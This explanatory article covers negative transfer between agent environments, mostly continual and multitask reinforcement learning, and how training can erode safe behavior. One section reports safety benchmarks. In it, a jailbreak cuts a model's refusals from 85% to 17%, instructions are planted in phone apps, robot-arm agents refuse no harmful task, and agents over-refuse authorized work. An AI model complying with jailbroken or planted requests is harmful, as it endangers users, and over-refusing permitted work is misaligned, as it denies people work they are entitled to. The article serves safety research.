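# When experience from one agent environment harms safe behavior in another

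## What transfer between environments means and how it is measured

Transfer is the effect that experience in one setting has on an agent's performance in another. In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that acts step by step towards a goal, such as software that plays a video game, a controller for a robot arm, or a language model that runs commands, clicks through websites and sends email. Transfer is usually considered useful because it means an agent doesn't have to learn every task from scratch. But experience with one task can also make an agent learn or perform another worse than it otherwise would. The agent may also become less safe in the new setting and carry out requests that it would earlier have declined.

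An agent may behave unsafely in a new environment because safe habits it learned elsewhere did not transfer, or because experience elsewhere damaged safe habits it would otherwise have shown.

### Environments, policies and rewards

An environment is the setting an agent acts in. It includes what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the setting responds and what earns a reward. A web shop and a robot arm on a laboratory bench are different environments.

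A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation. In current agents, a neural network computes the policy, and what the agent has learned is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

A reward is a number that scores what the agent did. A programming environment might return 1 when the agent's code passes its tests and 0 when it fails. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

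Researchers usually model an environment as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Changing any component creates a new environment, but benchmarks often change only the rewards and the next-state probabilities. A language model that moves from chat to a command line also gets new observations and actions, which is a bigger change than in most of the classical experiments.

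### Transfer as a difference

Call the source environment A and the target environment B. Transfer from A to B is a subtraction:

transfer = performance on B after experience in A − performance on B without experience in A

If the result is below zero, the agent has suffered negative transfer. The formula is trivial, but choosing the right baseline is less so. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, insisted that both terms must come from the same learning algorithm, once with the source data and once without. Comparing an agent that has seen A with the best available specialist in B would mislead, because the gap might come from the specialist's better algorithm. (They studied image classifiers and counted errors, not successes, so in their "negative transfer gap" a positive number is the bad one.)

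They also pointed out that negative transfer depends on how good the baseline is. A learner with no source experience and no labeled data from the target does little better than random, so it is hard for source experience to make it worse. For a language-model agent, "without experience in A" normally means the same model just before its training in A. That model can already do a great deal and has learned to refuse some requests, so there is more that training in A can damage.

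### Testing at once and testing after more training

After an agent trains in environment A, researchers can test it in environment B immediately or let it train in B first. The two methods may give opposite results, because an agent may start badly in B and then learn fast.

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), an early survey, calls the immediate difference the "jumpstart". The jumpstart doesn't measure how the agent learns in B. The survey's other measures involve training the agent in B, but each has a weakness. Measuring final performance requires knowing when learning has stopped, and the result doesn't show differences in learning speed. Total reward depends on how long the run lasts, and time to reach a threshold depends on the threshold chosen.

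Many later benchmarks use the area under the learning curve. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, defined forward transfer as

FT = (AUC − AUC₀) / (1 − AUC₀)

where AUC is the agent's average success rate over its whole training period in B, and AUC₀ is the same average for an agent that starts from scratch. Suppose the fresh agent averages 60% and the agent with experience in A averages 50%. Forward transfer is then (0.5 − 0.6) / 0.4, or −0.25: the experienced agent has lost a quarter of the room for improvement that the fresh one left.

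Measuring transfer from learning curves takes a second training run for every task. The benchmark *CORA* (2021) avoids this by testing the agent on each task before any training on it and comparing the score with that of a random agent. Pan and colleagues warn against equating this "zero-shot" transfer with transfer measured from learning curves. For safety, the zero-shot test is often the one that matters, because people use language-model agents in environments where nobody has trained them, and later good behavior does not undo an early harmful act.

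### Negative transfer, forgetting, interference and loss of plasticity

Researchers use the term "negative transfer" inconsistently. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025) reviewed its usage in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* and found that it means mutual disturbance between tasks in multitask learning, harm in either direction in continual learning, and harm from pretraining in work on fine-tuning. An invented example separates these effects. Two tasks, A and B, get equal training time, and the scores are the percentage of attempts that succeed.

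| What the network has trained on | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 |
| A only | 90 | 4 |
| B only | 5 | 80 |
| A, then B | 55 | 60 |
| Some task other than A, then B (average over many such tasks) | – | 75 |
| A and B together | 80 | 70 |

The column for B shows *negative transfer*. After training on A and then B, the network scores 60 on B, compared with 80 for a network trained only on B, so transfer is −20 points. When tested after training on A but before any training on B, it scores 4, compared with 10 for an untrained network. Transfer is then −6 points, but the low baseline leaves little room for a much larger drop.

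The column for A shows *forgetting*. The score falls 35 points, from 90 to 55, after training on B. *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning* (2022) defines forgetting the same way, as performance on a task right after learning it minus performance on it at the end of the sequence. If later training improves performance on the earlier task, the difference is negative, and the improvement is usually called backward transfer. Some benchmarks set negative values to zero, as Pan and colleagues do in their formula, so that a gain on one old task cannot cancel a loss on another in the average.

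The last row shows *interference*. The network trained on both tasks together scores 10 points lower on each task than a network trained on that task alone, because the two tasks make conflicting changes to the shared weights. This differs from forgetting because neither task was learned first.

*Loss of plasticity*, a declining ability to learn anything new regardless of what came before, is harder to see. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by comparing a network with a training history to a freshly initialized one, after both have trained on the final task. Almost the same comparison defines negative transfer, but negative transfer depends on which task came earlier. In the table, an average earlier task lowers performance on B by 5 points and task A lowers it by 20, so about 15 points of the loss are specific to A. *Reset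 & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) used this reasoning on robot-arm tasks, where a network could fail on one task and then learn the next one well, which a general loss of learning ability would not explain. Klein and colleagues note that plasticity can also decline within a single unchanging environment, in which case no transfer is involved. Several of these effects can occur in one experiment. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports both forgetting and loss of plasticity in the same runs on Atari games.

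The same terms apply to safety if refusing harmful requests is treated as a learned behavior. Suppose a model learns to refuse in chat and then trains on web tasks. If it now refuses fewer harmful requests in chat, that is forgetting, while a drop in refusals at a command line, where it was never trained, is negative transfer.

### How experience persists

Experience in A can affect B only if something carries it over. There are three routes: sequential training, joint training and stored notes.

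In sequential training, the agent learns A and then either learns B or works in B without further training, with one set of weights throughout. In joint training, the agent learns A and B during the same period, and examples from both update the same weights. With stored notes, the weights don't change. The agent records what happened in earlier tasks in an experience memory and retrieves some of these notes into its prompt when a new task looks similar.

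Pan and colleagues give a compact description of continual learning that has room for all this. Before task k there is a model h and some auxiliary information U; data D from the new task turn them into an updated pair:

(hₖ₋₁, Uₖ₋₁, Dₖ) → (hₖ, Uₖ)

In classical reinforcement learning, U might be a buffer of old experience that the network rehearses. With stored notes, U changes and h stays fixed. Joint training removes the index k, so the survey calls multitask learning a "timeless version" of continual learning.

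The baseline is harder to get for some routes of transfer than for others. With stored notes, an experimenter can empty the memory and run the same model again. With sequential training, the experimenter needs a copy of the weights saved before training on A, which outsiders seldom have for a commercial model. Joint training is the most expensive because someone has to train a second model without A.

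### Capability, disposition and the safety metrics

A capability is what an agent can do when it tries, while a disposition is what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes this distinction in nearly the same words, using "propensity" for disposition. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds that an agent able to do a task may still fail because a tendency distorts its decisions. A safe disposition is a tendency to refuse, ask, check or hold back when acting would cause harm.

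Tests of agent safety mostly rely on three measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test tasks that the agent carries out, and the refusal rate is the share that it declines. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless tasks that it declines. This third measure is needed because an agent that declines every task would score perfectly on the other two.

Over-refusal can look like incompetence because both leave the task undone. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) counts over-refusal only when the agent refused, stopped or avoided a necessary step while a safe way to finish was still open. The study uses matched versions of the same workflow, including one that looks risky but is authorized and one that looks routine but is unauthorized. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, behaved safely on 99.5% of the routine-looking unauthorized tasks but completed only 28.7% of the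 risky-looking authorized ones. That low completion rate could reflect caution or inability. A comparison of two variants of another model, Qwen3.8-27B, suggests how much caution can account for. The standard variant completed 37.1% of the risky-looking authorized tasks and behaved safely on 97.4% of the unauthorized ones, while an "uncensored" variant completed 90.2% and behaved safely on 66.4%.

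### Why attack success mixes willingness with competence

To carry out a harmful task an agent has to go ahead with it and then manage it. "Willing" here means only that the agent proceeds. So

attack success rate = share of harmful tasks it attempts × share of those attempts that succeed

Suppose an agent is willing to act in 50% of harmful cases and able to in 40%. If willingness and ability are independent, it completes 20% of them. If its skills then improve until it is able in 80% of cases, it completes 40%, so its attack success rate doubles even though its willingness has not changed.

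Independence is a strong assumption. The first figure would be 40% if the agent were willing to do every task it could do, and zero if it were willing to do only tasks it could not. After the improvement in skill, the possible range is 30% to 50%. The two shares alone therefore don't determine the result, so good benchmarks record what happened on each task.

An agent's competence at harmful tasks can change while its willingness to attempt them stays the same, as happened in a test with robot arms. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) sorted every episode into attack success, refusal or failed attempt, so the three rates add up to one. No model they tested refused anything. Yet the attack success rate of OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra rose from 72% to 94% as they raised its reasoning effort, the amount of thinking it does before acting. Because refusals stayed at zero, the rate of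 failed attempts fell by the same 22 points. However, many of the 36 tasks hide the danger in the scene, such as a wet cloth and a power strip, so an agent that goes ahead may not have noticed it. Willingness, as measured here, therefore depends partly on skill at spotting hazards as well as on disposition.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) shows the reverse case, in which a model's willingness changes while its competence stays intact. Every harmful task in this benchmark has a harmless version. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get around refusals, cut the refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 85% to 17%. With the jailbreak, the model scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse, compared with 82% on the harmless versions.

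Pairing each harmful task with a harmless twin also allows a correction for skill. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025), a test of web agents, takes only the pairs whose harmless task the agent can complete and reports the share in which it does not complete the harmful one. This normalized safety score corrects for skill only partly. Qwen-2-VL-72B refused 0.7% of harmful tasks and still scored 21.5%, presumably because it failed some harmful tasks whose twins it had completed. The breakdown by outcome separates skill from willingness more clearly. Human raters found that Qwen completed 22.2% of harmful tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.2%. As a share of the tasks each model attempted, however, the rates were about 22% and 17%, so most of the difference was in willingness.

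Some benchmarks correct for an agent's limited ability when choosing which cases to count. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which plants malicious instructions in phone apps, excludes cases where the agent never reached the planted text, so that failing to get that far isn't counted as safe behavior. Attack success rates from different benchmarks may therefore have different denominators.

Refusal rates can also mislead. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an automated judge may count "I lack the tools for this" as a refusal. A response can also count as both a refusal and a successful attack. In one benchmark that *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) examines, 5–28% of the scored attack successes also contain a refusal, because the agent called the harmful tool and declined as well. Refusals affect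 scores on harmless tasks too. *AgentHarm* gives zero to a harmless task that the agent refuses, and *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found that much of the drop in such scores under various defenses came from refusals rather than from tasks done badly.

### Comparing the transfer of safety with the transfer of skill

To show that safety transfers differently from skill, an experiment has to compare the same agent with and without experience in environment A. In environment B, it has to measure how well the agent completes harmless tasks and how often it proceeds with harmful tasks that require the same skills. It also has to measure over-refusal, which is how often the agent refuses harmless tasks. If refusals rise equally on harmful and harmless tasks, the agent has become more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

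A ten-point gain in skill is not equivalent to a ten-point gain in refusals, so comparing the raw changes settles little. A fairer measure is the share of the gain in A that also appears in B. Suppose training in A raises task completion by 30 points in A and 24 in B, and raises refusals of harmful tasks by 40 points in A and 10 in B. Then 80% of the skill gain has transferred, but only 25% of the safety gain. That would be good evidence that safety transfers less well, provided neither measure was already near its floor or ceiling. It would not be evidence of damage, since refusals in B still went up. Damage means that the agent proceeds with more harmful tasks in B than it would have without training in A. The case that the damage is specific to safety is strongest when skill in B holds steady or improves.

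Testing one finished model in two environments cannot show that experience in one made it less safe in the other. That requires a comparison with a version of the same model that lacks the experience, which Tur and colleagues did not have. They concluded from low refusal rates that safety training "transfers poorly to web tasks", a finding that safe behavior failed to carry over. Where the refusal rate is already zero, as it was on the robot arm, it would stay at zero even if further training destroyed every safe habit the agent has elsewhere.

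## Experiments with agents that learn tasks one after another

Researchers can easily compare a simulated robot that has earlier experience with one that lacks it, because training a new network takes only computing time. Continual reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns tasks one after another, therefore offers some of the clearest measurements of negative transfer. The scores record only whether a robot finished its task, and the robots have no harmful requests to refuse, so these experiments don't measure safety. But they show how training can damage a skill, which is a reason to check whether it damages safe habits too.

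### A task that is easy alone and hard after another

In the main demonstration, from 2024, Ahn and colleagues trained small networks in Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. They used two standard algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Both train an actor, the network that chooses actions, using a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow. SAC reuses old experience from a buffer, while PPO is "on-policy", meaning it learns only from what the current policy has just done.

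In the task push-wall, the arm pushes an object around a wall. A fresh network learned this within 3 million steps. Ahn and colleagues describe its success rate as close to 1, though elsewhere they put it at about 0.8 for SAC. But a network that had first trained for 3 million steps on another task, sweep-into, completely failed to learn push-wall with either algorithm. It then learned a third task, window-close, much better, though how well depended on the algorithm.

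Ahn and colleagues used plain fine-tuning, which leaves every weight free to change. This failure therefore can't be a result of holding important weights in place, which many continual-learning methods do to protect old skills and which makes new tasks harder to learn.

### Loss of plasticity as an explanation

A general decline in the ability to learn is the obvious suspect, and researchers have proposed several ways in which it could come about. Neurons can become dormant, meaning that almost no input activates them. As *SingularClip* (2026) explains, a dormant neuron receives no gradient, the quantity that training uses to adjust each weight, so the network has less capacity left to learn with. Weights can also grow too large. In a network whose output stays the same when all its weights double, the effective learning rate is

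α_eff = α / ‖θ‖

where α is the nominal learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. As the weights grow, learning slows down and can stall. The network's internal features may also become redundant, which lowers their rank, the number of independent directions in which they vary. Finally, the loss can become flat in many directions. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) describes this as a collapse in the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss function's curvatures, which leaves training with fewer directions to move in.

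Ahn and colleagues tracked four measures of plasticity loss across their three tasks, and the measures conflicted on push-wall. Many neurons were dormant and the feature rank was low, which suggested a loss of plasticity. But the Hessian's rank was high and the weights were still changing a lot, which suggested the opposite. The researchers also tried four published remedies, one for each measure, but each left success on push-wall well below that of a fresh network.

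Such conflicts also occur outside robotics. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) compared several measures on the same runs of image classifiers. On one sequence of tasks, weight size distinguished the two network architectures but not the training methods, while effective rank did distinguish the methods.

The much better result on window-close is also evidence against a general loss of learning ability. It isn't conclusive, because window-close may be easy enough for even an impaired network to learn.

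A test with an older method, Progress & Compress, gives better evidence. In that method, an "adaptor" feeds features from a store of earlier knowledge into the network learning the new task. Ahn and colleagues reset both the learning network and the adaptor to random weights, and the agent still struggled with push-wall. Without the adaptor, the reset network learned the task. In this case, at least, the old features caused the harm, not weights that had become less able to learn.

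### How often it happens

Because the result of a single task sequence could be due to chance, Ahn and colleagues ran 780 experiments with two tasks each. They selected 24 Meta-World tasks that a fresh network learns almost perfectly within 3 million steps and sorted them by name into eight groups, such as Door, Push and Sweep. They tested all 39 ordered pairs of groups that included Plate, Push or Sweep, including pairs of a group with itself. For each pair, they drew tasks at random and trained a network on one and then the other, with ten random seeds and both algorithms. They scored each run by the transfer to the second task, measured in success rates after training.

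Harm was common, and it depended on the tasks, their order and the algorithm. It was generally worse with PPO than with SAC. With SAC, Plate tasks rarely harmed other tasks or were harmed by them. Push tasks did little harm when they came first, but networks often learned them badly when they came second. Sweep tasks both harmed other tasks and were harmed by them. The researchers found similar patterns in 24 pairs of tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated control problems.

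This design is better at detecting harm from earlier experience than benefit, because a network without that experience already masters all 24 tasks, leaving little room for improvement.

A separate team later confirmed the harm in Meta-World but found a benefit in Atari games. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with resetting. With fine-tuning, forward transfer was −0.27 on three random sequences of ten Meta-World tasks, but +0.53 across seven modes of Freeway and +0.65 across ten modes of Space Invaders. Sun and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helped on the Atari games because the modes of one game have similar dynamics and goals.

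Task order also seems to matter in simulated parking. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learning perpendicular parking became slightly better at diagonal parking before they had trained on it. But after the switch to diagonal parking, PPO's performance on perpendicular parking dropped sharply. When the researchers reversed the task order, they saw signs that attempting parallel parking had left a bias that made later tasks harder to learn.

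All these experiments switch tasks abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* found that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when tasks change gradually, so these experiments may overstate the damage from it.

### Resetting and distilling

Ahn and colleagues' remedy, Reset & Distill, uses two networks. One learns each new task and then starts over, while the other accumulates what the first has learned. The procedure has four steps:

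1. Train the learning network on the first task in the usual way.
2. Run the trained policy, record the situations it meets and its action probabilities in each, and train the second network to reproduce those probabilities. This copying is called distillation.
3. Store a small sample of the records, and reset the learning network to random weights.
4. Train the reset network on the next task from scratch. Then distill its policy into the second network, using the stored samples from earlier tasks at the same time.

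The second network, with policy π₂, minimizes

loss = Σ KL(π_new ‖ π₂) + Σ KL(π₂ ‖ π_old)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The sum with π_new runs over situations from the new task, and the sum with π_old runs over stored situations from earlier tasks. Cutting the stored samples from 10,000 records per task to 1,000 made no noticeable difference.

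The researchers tested the method on sequences of eight tasks. They built an easy sequence from task pairs that had shown no negative transfer, a hard one with six pairs that had shown it, and a random one. The table gives the results for SAC in percentage points.

| Method | Transfer: easy | Transfer: hard | Transfer: random | Forgetting: easy | Forgetting: hard | Forgetting: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
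| Fine-tuning | −10 | −50 | −19 | 90 | 50 | 78 |
| ClonEx | −6 | −51 | −28 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Reset & Distill | 0 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

ClonEx is an earlier method that keeps a single network and makes it rehearse the stored behavior of old policies. It almost eliminated forgetting but did not reduce negative transfer on the hard sequence. An agent can therefore remember all its old tasks and still be worse at learning new ones. A fine-tuned agent appears to forget less on the hard sequence than on the easy one, but probably only because it had learned less there.

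The version Ahn and colleagues published in 2025, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, adds that methods designed to increase positive transfer don't solve the problem either.

### What a reset throws away

A reset removes useful knowledge as well as harmful knowledge, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot benefit from positive transfer. Sun and colleagues tried to keep that benefit. Before each new task, their agent briefly tries three starting points: random weights, the weights from the previous task, and a network distilled from all earlier tasks. It then continues with whichever scores best. On Meta-World, this brought forward transfer to about zero, which avoids the harm but provides no benefit. Forward transfer reached 0.68 on Freeway and 0.63 on Space Invaders. However, the choice depends on early scores, and an agent that scores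 well at first does not always learn fast.

Resets can limit learning even within a single task. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reset the actor and critic every 10,000 or 20,000 steps on a reaching task. The resets helped at first but then kept performance from improving further.

Ahn and colleagues started with a random network, which held nothing worth keeping. Resetting a pretrained model to random weights would erase everything it had learned, including any safe habits. Restoring a copy saved before the harmful training would keep the original habits but lose any acquired since. Distillation can help, but its loss function protects old behavior only in the recorded situations. If the records show a robot at work but include no case of it stopping for a person in its path, the loss does not directly protect its tendency to stop.

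### Losing skills that come into play late

Fine-tuning without a reset can also destroy wanted behavior, as Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024). They studied agents that already had a skill but needed it only late in a new task. While such an agent practices the early part of the task, it rarely or never reaches the situations where the old skill applies, and changes to its shared weights can ruin the skill before the agent needs it.

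In one experiment, a robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, all in one episode. Pretraining had taught it only the last two stages. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success rate at pushing the object around the wall had fallen to zero, even though the network had only partly forgotten the skill and still gave high probability to some of the correct actions. Overall, the fine-tuned agent did about as well as one trained from scratch, so the transfer from pretraining was zero rather than negative.

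When the researchers made the agent rehearse recorded pretrained behavior during fine-tuning, it completed all four stages 80% of the time. The choice of situations to rehearse mattered. Another technique, kickstarting, penalizes the agent for departing from the pretrained policy in the situations it currently meets. In the dungeon game NetHack, kickstarting raised the best score for a neural network from about 5,000 points to over 10,000. But the agent had trouble retaining its skill at a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon, which it did not reach early in fine-tuning. Rehearsing recorded games preserved that skill better.

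A safe habit that matters only in rare situations could be vulnerable in the same way, since an agent would seldom encounter those situations in ordinary training. The experiments did not include such a habit. Wołczyk and colleagues note that rehearsal can also stop an agent from improving where the old policy was poor.

### Experience with many tasks

If harm depends on which task came before, more varied experience might reduce it. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, using Banyan, a grid world where an agent combines objects in the right order to make a goal object. The agent trained on ten sets of tasks in sequence, and the researchers varied how many map layouts and recipe structures each set contained.

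With greater variety, the agent's success dropped less at every switch, and with enough variety it began each new set at about the success rate it had reached on the previous one. But too much variety stalled learning over the whole sequence. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures per set, success at the end of each set rose from 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, it rose only from 79% on the third to 81% on the tenth, although this agent's success on the first set rose from 77% to 93% without further training on it. Seth and colleagues conclude that the network kept improving at what the tasks had in common but stopped learning what was specific to each new set. They suspect that features learned early bias later learning.

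Seth and colleagues tried continual backprop, which targets loss of plasticity, as well as replay of old tasks, separate output layers for each set, larger networks and a transformer. None restored steady improvement at high variety. This supports Ahn and colleagues' view that loss of plasticity is not the whole explanation. But Seth and colleagues compared more varied experience with less varied experience, not with a fresh network, so their result shows stalled learning rather than negative transfer in the strict sense.

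### Large pretrained robot models

The most serious challenge to the older results comes from large models. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune pretrained vision-language-action models on one manipulation task after another, without any added method to prevent forgetting. These models take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements.

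Across three sets of tasks, average forgetting was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 percentage points, so on the last set the models improved at earlier tasks. Success on tasks outside the training sequence rose by 3 to 6 points. Training on earlier tasks did not visibly harm later ones either. Final success was 81%, 93% and 90%, compared with 80%, 92% and 88% for a method that gives each task its own added weights so that tasks cannot affect one another. The researchers tried three other task orders on one of the sets and got almost the same result. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports similar resistance to forgetting.

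Hu and colleagues then removed parts of their recipe one at a time. The table shows the results on one set of tasks.

| Version | Final success (%) | Forgetting (points) | Change on untrained tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2 | 0.3 | +5.6 |
| Supervised training instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 | −50.4 |
| Small network | 13.1 | 11.4 | −56.2 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | −51.5 |

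The small network's modest forgetting score is misleading, because it ended with little skill at anything.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the pretrained weights W₀ and learns only a correction BA, so that W = W₀ + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. Hu and colleagues found that the correction's rank didn't have to be especially low, since a version with a much higher rank lost only 0.6 points to forgetting. They suggest that LoRA helps by preventing drastic changes concentrated in a few layers.

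To explain the effect of size, they estimated how strongly training on a new task disturbs what the model learned in pretraining:

E = gᵀFg / gᵀg

Here g is the gradient for the new task, and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive performance on the pretraining tasks is to each weight. A high E means that training on the new task changes weights that the pretraining tasks depend on. E was 0.02 for the large model (7 billion parameters) and 0.16 for the small one (12 million). In a large network, most directions in which the weights can change barely affect what the network has already learned.

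Whether reinforcement learning reduces forgetting is more disputed. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting depends on how far the fine-tuned policy moves from the original one, measured by KL divergence on the new task. On-policy reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original policy, while supervised training can end up far away. But *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning of language models can retain old abilities about as well as an on-policy method if researchers choose its settings with retention in mind. On-policy learning also doesn't guarantee retention. Hu and colleagues' model lost 41 points to forgetting under reinforcement learning without LoRA, and an agent trained with PPO, which is also on-policy, lost its ability to park.

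These results show that forgetting is not inevitable, but they don't overturn the finding that some tasks harm others. Before fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues' models already succeeded at more than half of the tasks in each of the three sets, and the tasks within a set resemble one another. Ahn and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and moved them between tasks that could be very different.

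## Experiments with joint training and with meta-learning

In joint training, tasks can interfere with one another through the weights they share. Meta-learning also trains an agent on many tasks, to help it adapt quickly to new ones. Both methods usually maximize average performance across tasks, which can rise while performance on some tasks gets worse.

### Gradient conflict

For each task, training computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights improves that task fastest. (Most papers use the gradient of the loss, which points the opposite way, but the arithmetic is the same.) Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, meaning that they point more than 90 degrees apart. Take a network with only two weights and two tasks:

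g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1)

The inner product is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4, so the gradients conflict. Ordinary joint training follows their average, (1.5, 0.5). For a small step in this direction, the change in each task's performance is proportional to the inner product of the average and that task's gradient, which is +6 for task 1 and −1 for task 2. Task 2 gets worse because task 1's longer gradient dominates the average.

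PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", is a method from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. It removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂ = (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁ = (−1, 1) + ¼ × (4, 0) = (0, 1)

The average of the projected gradients is (1, 1.5), which improves both tasks.

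| Step | Direction | Change on task 1 | Change on task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1.5, 0.5) | +6 | −1 | +5 |
| Average after projection | (1, 1.5) | +4 | +0.5 | +4.5 |

PCGrad leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged. With more than two tasks, it compares each gradient with the others in random order, and removing one conflict can create another.

The plain average has the larger total in the table, which is why Yu and colleagues say that conflict is not harmful on its own. They argue that it does damage when two other conditions hold: one gradient is much longer than the other, and the loss has high curvature. Under high curvature, the gradients change quickly along the step. A real step then helps the dominant task less than the gradient predicts and hurts the other task more. For two tasks, they proved that one PCGrad update gives a lower total loss than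 an ordinary update if the curvature is high enough, the step is large enough, and

cos φ ≤ −2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

where φ is the angle between the gradients. The example meets this last condition, since its cosine is −0.71 and the right-hand side is −0.63.

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad with the SAC algorithm in Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark that Ahn and colleagues used for sequential training. With plain joint training, a single network learned fewer than half of the tasks in both a set of 10 and the full set of 50. With PCGrad, it learned all 10 and about 70% of the 50. Agents trained separately on each task eventually did equally well, but they needed about 2 million more samples on the small set and 15 million more on the large one. Interference had therefore kept the plain network from learning more than half of the 10 tasks. A variant that changed the length of the combined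 gradient but not its direction did much worse than full PCGrad.

### Conflict, reward scale or network size

Later researchers questioned whether conflict had caused the failures. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) believed that plain joint training had done so badly in Yu and colleagues' experiments because Yu's team had not normalized the rewards. Without normalization, tasks with large rewards can dominate training. Another team that did normalize them had already got considerably better results from plain joint training. Kurin and colleagues modified that team's normalization, enlarged the buffer of stored experience and penalized large weights in the actor. Adding up the task losses then worked as well as PCGrad on the 10 tasks. On the 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not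 statistically significant. A run on the 50 tasks took more than a week with PCGrad, compared with about 15 hours for the simple sum.

Kurin and colleagues also proved that PCGrad is equivalent to changing the weight of each task. In the example above, the projected gradients add up to (2, 3), which equals 1.25g₁ + 3g₂, so projection gives task 2 more than twice the weight of task 1. The researchers suggest that this reweighting reduces differences in reward scale between tasks, which normalization does with less computation. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad depends on the random order of its projections to work well, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always right.

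PCGrad's original scores have also been hard to reproduce. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) reached 70.5% on the 10 tasks and 45.8% on the 50, compared with the published 90% and 70%. They think the original experiments used a version of Meta-World that no longer exists. PCGrad was still among the best methods they tried.

They also found that the benchmark's designers had replaced its reward functions without documenting the change. The old reward for the pick-place task reached about 1,200 per time step, while the new rewards stay between 0 and 10 on every task. All the multitask methods did better with the new rewards. PaCo, for example, rose from 26% to 74% on the 10 tasks. This supports the view that reward scale affects multitask performance, although the new rewards also differ in design, and some of the old ones didn't produce a good policy even when an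 agent optimized them well.

Two studies with PPO are more favorable to gradient projection. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) found that resolving gradient conflicts consistently improved performance. The worst conflicts were in the critic, and the study identifies learning the critic's estimates as the main bottleneck. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) applied projection to the separate reward terms within each robot task. Across 13 tasks, the benefit grew with the amount of measured conflict (rank correlation 0.74).

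Their method also ranks the reward terms. When a reward for doing the task conflicts with a term for stability or efficiency, such as a penalty for exceeding joint limits, the method changes only the gradient of the stability or efficiency term. Older robot controllers often put balance or obstacle avoidance first instead. Removing a conflict can therefore weaken a safeguard or protect it, depending on which objective has priority.

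Network size appears to matter more than either projection or specialized design. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), a simple network matched or beat three specialized multitask architectures once it had as many parameters. Most of the benefit came from the critic, since shrinking it lowered success substantially while shrinking the actor made little difference. Large networks trained on few tasks showed signs of lost plasticity, but similar networks trained on more tasks did not.

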